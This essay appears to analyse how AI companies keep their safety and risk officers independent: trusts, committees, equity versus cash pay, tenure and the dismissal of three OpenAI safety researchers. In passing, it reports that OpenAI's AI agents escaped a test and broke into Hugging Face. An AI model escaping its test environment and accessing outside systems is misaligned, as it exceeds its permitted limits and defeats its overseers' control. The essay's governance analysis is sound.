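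Anthropic's board chose the first trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Trustees now choose new members, but they must consult the company's directors and chief executive. Each term lasts one year. Hamilton distrusted reappointment, but here the other trustees grant it, so a trustee who annoys the company can stay on as long as she keeps their support. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that short terms make the trustees reassess one another often.

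The Trust's weakness is its distance from decisions about particular models. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, though it can replace most of the directors who could, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. In 2023, a company spokesperson said the same in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* and added that the Trust could not remove any other employee. Trustees may ask for information, but the company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement that the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

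The Trust's trustees have no money at stake, but the directors they appoint may. According to Anthropic, those directors became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that he and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists non-founder directors among the people whose share sales the prospectus restricts, which suggests that at least some of these directors own shares.

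Stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Morley and his co-authors defend this as a failsafe for an untested institution. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay written before the listing, treats it as a reason for doubt. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. People with billions of dollars in shares could therefore overrule the trustees, the only people without any, in a dispute over whether to hold back a profitable model.

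### OpenAI's committee and advisory group

OpenAI's main check on releases is the Safety and Security Committee. It is part of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the commercial company and appoints and removes all its directors. An agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025 confirmed that the committee may halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

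The committee had four members in November 2025, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025). Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings only as an observer. The other three members also sat on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies non-profits, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." It is unclear what the members earn from this work or whether any have equity.

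Even with Kolter off the commercial board, a financial motive remains, because the Foundation owns 26 per cent of the company. According to TechRadar, OpenAI was likely to seek a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would make this stake worth $325 billion. If a delayed release lowered the company's value by 1 per cent, the Foundation would lose $3.25 billion. A Foundation director is in much the same position as the mayor of Monroeville with his village budget, except that the Foundation's mission also gives it reasons to stop a dangerous model.

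Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, said the commitments in the 2025 agreements could be "a really big deal" or only words on paper. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which unless the committee publishes its decisions.

Before a release, a separate body, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated to act for him makes the final decision, although the committee can intervene. The group is internal, so OpenAI's management presumably chooses and pays its members and can dismiss them.

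OpenAI has also been moving some safety work closer to the researchers who build its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*. This may help testers find problems before the developers have made most of their choices, but it may also put testers under managers who want to release the models they are delaying.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

American companies can usually dismiss employees at will, and their risk officers have no protection like a Fed governor's. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people, who turned out to be the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said it had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

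Part of the dispute goes back to July, when AI agents made by OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was its technical contact. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

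Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their version in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working on a commitment between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

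In Wang's case, an executive had given her access to an inbox for recruiting, and she said the IT department failed to remove that access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about new model designs to The Information, a technology news site.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe the breach. In the statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company also insisted that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

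Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this who is right. A company with dangerous technology has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the evidence. OpenAI had also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. But even if the dismissals were justified, they can frighten the remaining risk officers, who don't know what their former colleagues did wrong.

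The three researchers wrote that they knew of one allegation, about a memo to the board, only as a rumour. OpenAI had never raised it with them, so they had no chance to respond. If OpenAI had given them notice and a chance to reply, as the Supreme Court required for Lisa Cook, it could still have dismissed them, but the accusations would have been clear.

Unearned equity increases what employees lose if they are dismissed. Most of Anthropic's stock units take four years to earn, and employees normally lose the unearned part when they leave. At the time of the listing, unearned units covered 1.03 billion shares, worth about $85 billion, or an average of $16 million per employee. A risk officer whom the company can dismiss for any reason may fear losing $16 million for giving unwelcome advice.

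### Evaluators and auditors from outside

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to thezvi, Anthropic kept to this promise in its prospectus, but would slow its AI development only if the rest of the industry did the same. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce the details within weeks. Nobody outside the company then knew who would pay the assessors or how easily OpenAI could end their contracts.

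Six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, made a looser promise on 29 September in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that dislikes an auditor's findings can end the arrangement without breaking the law. Illinois's audits, due to start in 2028, should be harder to avoid because the state requires them. Even so, an auditor may be reluctant to criticise a company that chooses and pays it.

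Suppose an evaluator gets $6 million of its $10 million budget from one AI company. If a harsh report ends the contract, the evaluator may have to lay off more than half its staff. Taking no money from the company would remove this risk, but the evaluator would still need permission to examine unreleased models, and the company could punish it by giving the next model to someone else.

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. Koch points out that OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after signing the accord, reportedly over sharing information with the kind of outside evaluator the accord calls for. Korbak and his colleagues asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would also protect the company's secrets, since employees would know in advance what they may not share.

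### Which pressures remain

| | Who appoints her? | Who pays her? | Who can remove her? | Does she gain if the company's value rises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk officer at Anthropic | The company | The company, largely in equity | The company | Yes |
| Anthropic trustee | The other trustees, after consulting the company | Presumably the company, for her time | The other trustees, by not reappointing her | Not through Anthropic shares |
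| Member of OpenAI's safety committee | Presumably the Foundation's board | Unclear | Presumably the Foundation's board | The Foundation does; her own stake is unclear |
| Member of OpenAI's advisory group | Presumably the company | The company | The company | Unclear, but likely if she has equity |
| Embedded evaluator | Her own organisation, under a contract with the company | Unclear | Probably the company, by ending the contract | Unclear |

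Money and career concerns can sway a decision through four channels, and Anthropic's rules for its staff mainly restrict one of them, trading on inside knowledge. Its risk officers still gain when the share price rises, and the company still controls their pay and jobs. The trustees are much better protected from both influences, but they don't carry out the safety tests.

The hope of a later job affects outside evaluators most. An evaluator on an ordinary salary who knows what AI companies pay has a strong reason not to offend a future employer. She might instead try to impress the company by finding serious faults, as some SEC lawyers seem to have done with tough lawsuits. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems behave as intended. Wang led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in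 2025. Neither career suggests that leniency got them hired. According to Koch, OpenAI told Balesni that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

Anthropic's listing also creates a new temptation for outside evaluators. An evaluator who discovers a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model could bet against the company's shares before anyone else knows. Insider trading law may forbid this, but Anthropic's selling plans are for employees and would not delay her trade. Her contract would need its own trading rule, which would also have to cover Anthropic's competitors, because bad news for one AI company can be good news for another.

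## Could AI risk officers be paid like judges or central bankers?

Since 2024, people who work on AI safety have debated paying risk officers in cash instead of equity, so that raising the alarm does not cost them money. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its public mission could lead it to delay or give up opportunities at the expense of its share price, according to NDTV Profit. A risk officer paid the same value in cash would not lose money if the share price fell for that reason.

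A second proposal would protect risk officers' jobs. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, would give a company's safety teams some of the Fed's independence. Neither proposal is enough alone, because an officer may worry about the value of her shares, losing her job, or both.

### Arguments for keeping the shares

An officer's shares may make her warnings more believable. If she owns $10 million in company stock and still recommends a delay that could cost her $500,000, her colleagues can see that she means it. Economists call this a *costly signal*.

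A warning is more credible when a risk officer would lose money on her equity by giving it, but the prospect of that loss also makes her less likely to speak. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance that a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and a warning would cost her $500,000. The company needs to know about the risk, but she may decide that one in ten is not worth the loss and wait until she is nearly certain. Her managers then learn very little from her silence. A well-run company would also decide beforehand which test results should stop a release, so that it wouldn't matter who reported them or how much money she lost. Defenders of equity can fairly answer that few companies are so well run. Such thresholds are hard to write in advance, and managers do consider who is speaking in a close case.

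Shares may also help risk officers fit in. Engineers might accept an expensive decision more readily from someone paid like themselves than from someone on a special contract, whom they could see as part of a rival camp. This is plausible but speculative, and people outside the company have the opposite worry. They cannot observe an officer's loyalties, but they can see that she gets richer when the model goes on sale. One can take both objections seriously and still prefer cash, given how much money is now at stake.

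Another objection is that cash can bias people too. If a company pays an officer $1 million a year and can dismiss her at will, she has a strong reason not to annoy her managers. Switching from shares to cash neither creates nor solves this problem, because she would lose her future pay in either form if they dismissed her.

The most practical objection is that if only risk officers have to give up the chance to profit from shares, researchers who care about both safety and money may choose to build models instead. In April 2026 some of Anthropic's shareholders, including employees, could sell shares for about $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). An employee who received $600,000 of shares at that price would have had $1.9 million of them at the listing price of $83 in November, while a colleague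 who took cash would still have had $600,000. Some employees also plan to donate most of their shares, so charities would miss out on the gain if those employees were paid in cash.

A company could offer risk officers extra cash, though no ordinary supplement would match the gain from shares that triple in seven months. But shares can also fall by two-thirds, and a guaranteed sum has some value to a person with a mortgage.

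Two more inventive schemes fail because nobody can measure the results. One is to pay an evaluator nothing until events prove her right, and then give her a huge prize. If the company heeds her warning and drops the model, nobody may ever learn whether she was right. Only people with savings could afford to take the job, too. The other is to give officers shares that pay out only if AI turns out to be safe and greatly benefits the world, but somebody would have to judge whether it had, perhaps decades later.

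A company could also look for people who don't mind losing money. Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. The question may put off a few people who only want to get rich, but a candidate can easily give the right answer when she is still years away from having $10 million to lose.

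### Thirty officers and $18 million

The figures in this example are illustrative. A company employs thirty risk officers, each with a salary of $400,000 and new shares worth $600,000 a year. It replaces the new shares with cash, so each officer now earns $1 million in cash. The extra cash comes to

$$30 \times \$600{,}000 = \$18{,}000{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

A large AI company could easily pay $18 million in cash instead of shares. Anthropic's revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), or about $18 million every three and a half hours. The company would also issue $18 million less in new shares, which benefits its existing shareholders. A start-up with little money might have good reason to pay in shares, but Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, as thezvi notes from the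 prospectus.

Paying a risk officer in cash does much less to reduce her financial interest in the share price if she has been at the company for years. If she already owns $10 million of its shares, a delay to the next model that lowers their value by 5 per cent would cost her $500,000.

| Arrangement, one year later | Company shares she owns | Her loss if they fall by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| She still receives new shares | $10.6 million | $530,000 |
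| She receives cash but keeps her old shares | $10 million | $500,000 |
| She receives cash and has sold 45% of her old shares | $5.5 million | $275,000 |
| She receives cash and has sold all her old shares | None | None |

In the first year, cash pay reduces her loss by only $30,000. Selling the old shares reduces it far more. In early 2027, Anthropic's selling limits would leave her roughly in the position shown in the third row.

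Nobody knows how much a particular delay would lower a company's value, but a 5 per cent change is not unusual for a newly listed company. Anthropic's shares ended their first day 17.1 per cent above the issue price and fell by as much as 10 per cent before trading opened the next morning, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. Gulf News attributed the drop to fears of insider selling and a fall in other AI shares, not a safety problem.

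If an AI risk officer has been promised shares that she has not yet earned, the company could convert them into a fixed sum at the share price on the day she takes the job. If it owes her $4 million of shares over the next four years, it would instead pay her $1 million in cash each year, whatever happened to the price. She would still lose the remaining payments if the company dismissed her, so the conversion protects her properly only if the company needs a good reason to dismiss her.

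The thirty officers also only give advice. At Anthropic, a 5 per cent fall in the share price would cost Dario Amodei about $1 billion. The company's share structure would let him give up most of this stake and keep his power. The seven founders jointly control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Each founder can sell or give away 98 per cent of the stock he or she held at the listing and still have a say in how to vote that share, according to Mint. If Amodei kept only 2 per cent of his stock, worth about $400 million, the same fall would cost him $20 million. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, but the pledges are not binding.

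### A protected office inside the company

Caputo's proposal starts from how OpenAI handled risk in 2024. Its Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to refer a case to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive chose the group's members after consulting the board. Members of the group rotated every year, and no written rule protected them from removal. The board was meant to check the chief executive, but it depended for its information on people he had chosen. If the Preparedness Team found a risk and the advisory group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing.

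Caputo would require board approval of the group's members, protect the members and the testing team from removal, and give both a separate fund that did not depend on the company's growth. He takes the idea of a separate fund from the Fed, which pays its expenses with interest from government securities and doesn't have to ask Congress for money.

The company could afford the fund. Paying thirty officers $1 million each indefinitely would require $750 million in government bonds that paid 4 per cent a year, which is about 0.6 per cent of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic had in June. But testing a model also takes computing power and access to the model, and the company controls both. If a team has to wait three weeks for access, it is not very independent, even if it is well paid. The company would therefore have to promise access in the same document that sets up the fund.

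Caputo concedes that protected safety teams would slow managers down and use money that could go into useful products. He considers these normal drawbacks of regulation. AI companies claim to serve both the public and their investors, and he thinks the people working to serve the public need protection from investors' interests.

One of his two main examples, the FTC, has since lost its protection in *Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning hardly applies to a company, though. He argued that voters must be able to hold the president responsible for what regulators do. The people a dangerous model might harm do not elect the company's chief executive. Shareholders have some claim to hold managers responsible, but the risk officer is supposed to resist the influence of their wish for a higher share price.

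### The public rules, one at a time

A fixed salary is the easiest rule to copy. The company can promise it in a contract that includes no bonuses for launching models on time. It would also have to keep managers of delayed products out of decisions on the officer's promotion. A fixed sum would soon fall behind in an industry where pay rises quickly, so the contract needs a formula for raises, much as Madison proposed tying judges' pay to the value of wheat. The company could link the officer's raises to the average cash salary of its researchers, but not to their total pay, which includes shares and would again give the officer an interest in the share price.

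The rule on old shares is harder to copy because of tax. Suppose an officer exercised her options years ago at $2.89 a share, the average exercise price of Anthropic's outstanding options in June 2026. At $83 a share, nearly all of her $10 million in shares would be profit. Taxed at 20 per cent, she would owe about $1.9 million in federal tax when she sold.

A federal official could defer that tax with a certificate of divestiture, but an AI company's employee cannot. Section 1043 of Title 26 of the U.S. Code (2015) covers only federal executive branch officials, federal judges, and their spouses and minor or dependent children. According to the accompanying regulation (CustomsMobile, last checked for updates in February 2026), easing the burden of a forced sale helps the government attract and keep good staff. It would help an AI company do the same, but Congress would have to change the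 law.

The company could compensate her instead. She would have owed the tax anyway if she had sold later, so she mainly loses the use of the money until then. If she would otherwise have kept the shares for five more years, and $1.9 million could earn 5 per cent a year, the loss is about $530,000 before tax. For thirty officers in her position, the company would make one-time payments totalling about $16 million. She might still refuse, because she expects the shares to do much better than 5 per cent.

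A new NRC employee who owns banned shares stays off related work until she has sold them. That would not work for a risk officer, because all her work concerns her own company. The company would have to exempt her from its limits on selling shares, or appoint her only after she has sold them.

A notice period for trades works less well at an AI company than at the Fed. The Fed's interest-rate secrets usually come out within a few weeks, but an AI company may know about a problem for months. Suppose an officer learns on 1 March that a model has failed an important test and will miss its 1 July launch. If she set up a selling plan that day, even Anthropic's 60-day wait would let her sell on 30 April, well before investors heard about the delay. The law forbids setting up a plan using such knowledge, but outsiders may find it hard to prove what she knew. It would be safer to fix the sale dates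 when she accepts the job, before she has seen any test results.

She also needs a rule about other companies' shares. An officer who sells her employer's shares and buys a competitor's has a financial reason to hold up her employer's next model. The company could publish a list of banned shares, as the NRC does, but the list would have to go well beyond direct competitors. Anthropic has committed to about $900 billion of long-term purchases and leases, according to Mint, including large contracts with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Advanced Micro Devices and Broadcom. A long delay at Anthropic could affect all of these suppliers, some of which are also investors in Anthropic or will be.

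Broad index funds solve most of this problem. After paying the tax, the officer has about $8.1 million to invest. If she buys a fund that holds 2 per cent of its money in her employer, a 5 per cent fall in the employer's shares costs her about $8,000. A warning about AI in general could cost her much more. If AI companies and their suppliers make up 30 per cent of the fund and all fall by 5 per cent, she loses about $121,000. A Fed governor has the same difficulty with interest rates. Unlike the governor, the risk officer can avoid it by buying government bonds or a fund that leaves out technology companies.

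A life term, or even the 14 years of a Fed governor, would make little sense for a job that may require different skills in three years. The one-year rotation at OpenAI's advisory group gave members little time to build experience. A term of about five years, without reappointment, seems a reasonable compromise. When it ends, though, the officer may return to ordinary work under a manager whose product she once delayed. A guaranteed year's pay after her term would at least give her time to look for a job elsewhere.

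A company could follow the ruling in *Cook* and remove a risk officer only for cause, after giving notice and a chance to reply. It would list the grounds for removal, such as fraud, neglect or leaking secrets, and would exclude disagreement about a model's risks. People without shares in the company should decide whether to remove the officer. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust could do this.

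The protection also has to cover demotion, because an officer who keeps her salary but loses access to new models can no longer do her job. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who worked at OpenAI for three years, writes that the company moved the head of its Preparedness Team to other work under unclear circumstances.

Even a careful contract may protect the officer's income better than her position. A court order kept Lisa Cook in office, but American courts rarely make a company keep employing someone. If the officer has three years left at $1 million a year, the company may be able to dismiss her for about $3 million, while a delay that lowered the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 0.1% would cost its shareholders $1.5 billion. The contract would be stronger if dismissing her also paused the release she was reviewing until the board's safety committee had heard from her.

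An AI risk officer's earned pay needs protection too. According to Saunders, OpenAI used to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned, worth millions of dollars, if they criticised the company. OpenAI has since withdrawn these terms under pressure. He argues that while they were in force, the company could have dismissed a dissenting member of the Safety Advisory Group and then pressed that person to stay silent in public and with the government.

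Limits on later jobs are probably the hardest rule to copy. Section 207 restricts former officials through criminal law, but a company can use only contracts, and California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, does not enforce most promises not to work for a competitor. A company could keep a departing officer on staff for six months without access to new models, but she could resign and give up the money. The company has more control over internal moves. For example, it could bar her for two years from any internal job that pays in shares, so that she could not approve a model and then join its sales team a month later with a large share award.

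### Rules that the company can rewrite

The Constitution protects judges' salaries, and Congress cannot change it by an ordinary vote. Congress protected Fed governors by statute, and an inspector general who did not report to the NRC's ethics lawyers found the gaps in the NRC's records. Each of these safeguards comes from outside the office it protects. A company that gives its risk officers fixed pay and tenure can usually take both away.

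OpenAI's non-profit board had more formal power than any risk officer would have under these proposals. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman on the grounds that he had not been consistently candid with it, but he returned within days and new directors gradually replaced the old board. Caputo concludes from this that internal institutions may not be enough even with strong protections, and that outside regulation remains necessary.

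Anthropic has put more of its arrangements into its corporate documents, which are harder to change than a policy. But these documents also provide for a time when the Trust's special shares no longer exist. The company said in its filing that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to The Standard. Some flexibility is sensible for an untested institution, but a risk officer needs to know that the company won't use it when she recommends against a release.

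A company can make its promises harder to break by giving someone else the right to enforce them. A contract with a risk officer gives her this right, but she may accept a payment to give it up. An agreement with a state attorney general, like the one OpenAI made with California's in 2025, would be stronger than such a contract if it set the terms of risk officers' pay and dismissal, because the company would need the state's consent to change them.

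*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for employees of AI companies, explains that California and the European Union already regulate how the largest developers evaluate models, manage risks and report incidents, and that their rules protect whistleblowers. That protection helps an officer who reports a serious danger, but it is less useful to one who gives unwelcome advice for two years and then loses her job in a reorganisation, because she would have to show that she lost it partly because of the advice.

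### Officers inside and evaluators outside

An officer inside the company knows things an outsider might miss, such as which tests the engineers skipped or which results surprised them. She can also object early, when the company may be able to fix a problem with a week's work instead of cancelling a launch. These are good reasons to keep risk officers on the staff, even though the company pays them.

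Risk officers have sources of bias besides money. Saunders doubts that people who have spent years building a system and making it safe can think critically about what might still go wrong. Paying them in cash doesn't address this, and a five-year term may make it worse. He wants every high-risk decision to involve some people without a conflict of interest. Outside evaluators have no product of their own to defend, but they may depend on the company for their next contract.

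A common fund would reduce that dependence. Suppose six companies each pay $10 million a year into it, and an independent body hires the evaluators and assigns them to companies. An evaluator who writes a harsh report would keep her job and salary, because the company she criticised didn't choose her and provides only a sixth of the fund. If membership were voluntary, an angry company could stop paying and deny evaluators access to its models, so a law would have to require both payment and access.

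The same evaluators could work for the government. A recruit who had to sell her Anthropic shares to join a federal agency could apply to defer the tax, a benefit no AI company can offer. But her federal salary would probably be less than half of what Anthropic pays some engineers, excluding shares. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the agency's head for any reason.

In 2024, an early version of California's bill SB 1047 would have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to advise the state's attorney general. Saunders hoped that it would recruit people who understood the technology and could speak for the public in high-risk decisions. Anthropic successfully argued for removing the division from the bill, saying that its mandate was too vague and that it might hold back innovation. The governor then vetoed the bill. The president would have had no power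 to dismiss the division's staff, but a recruit from Anthropic could not have deferred the tax on her shares.
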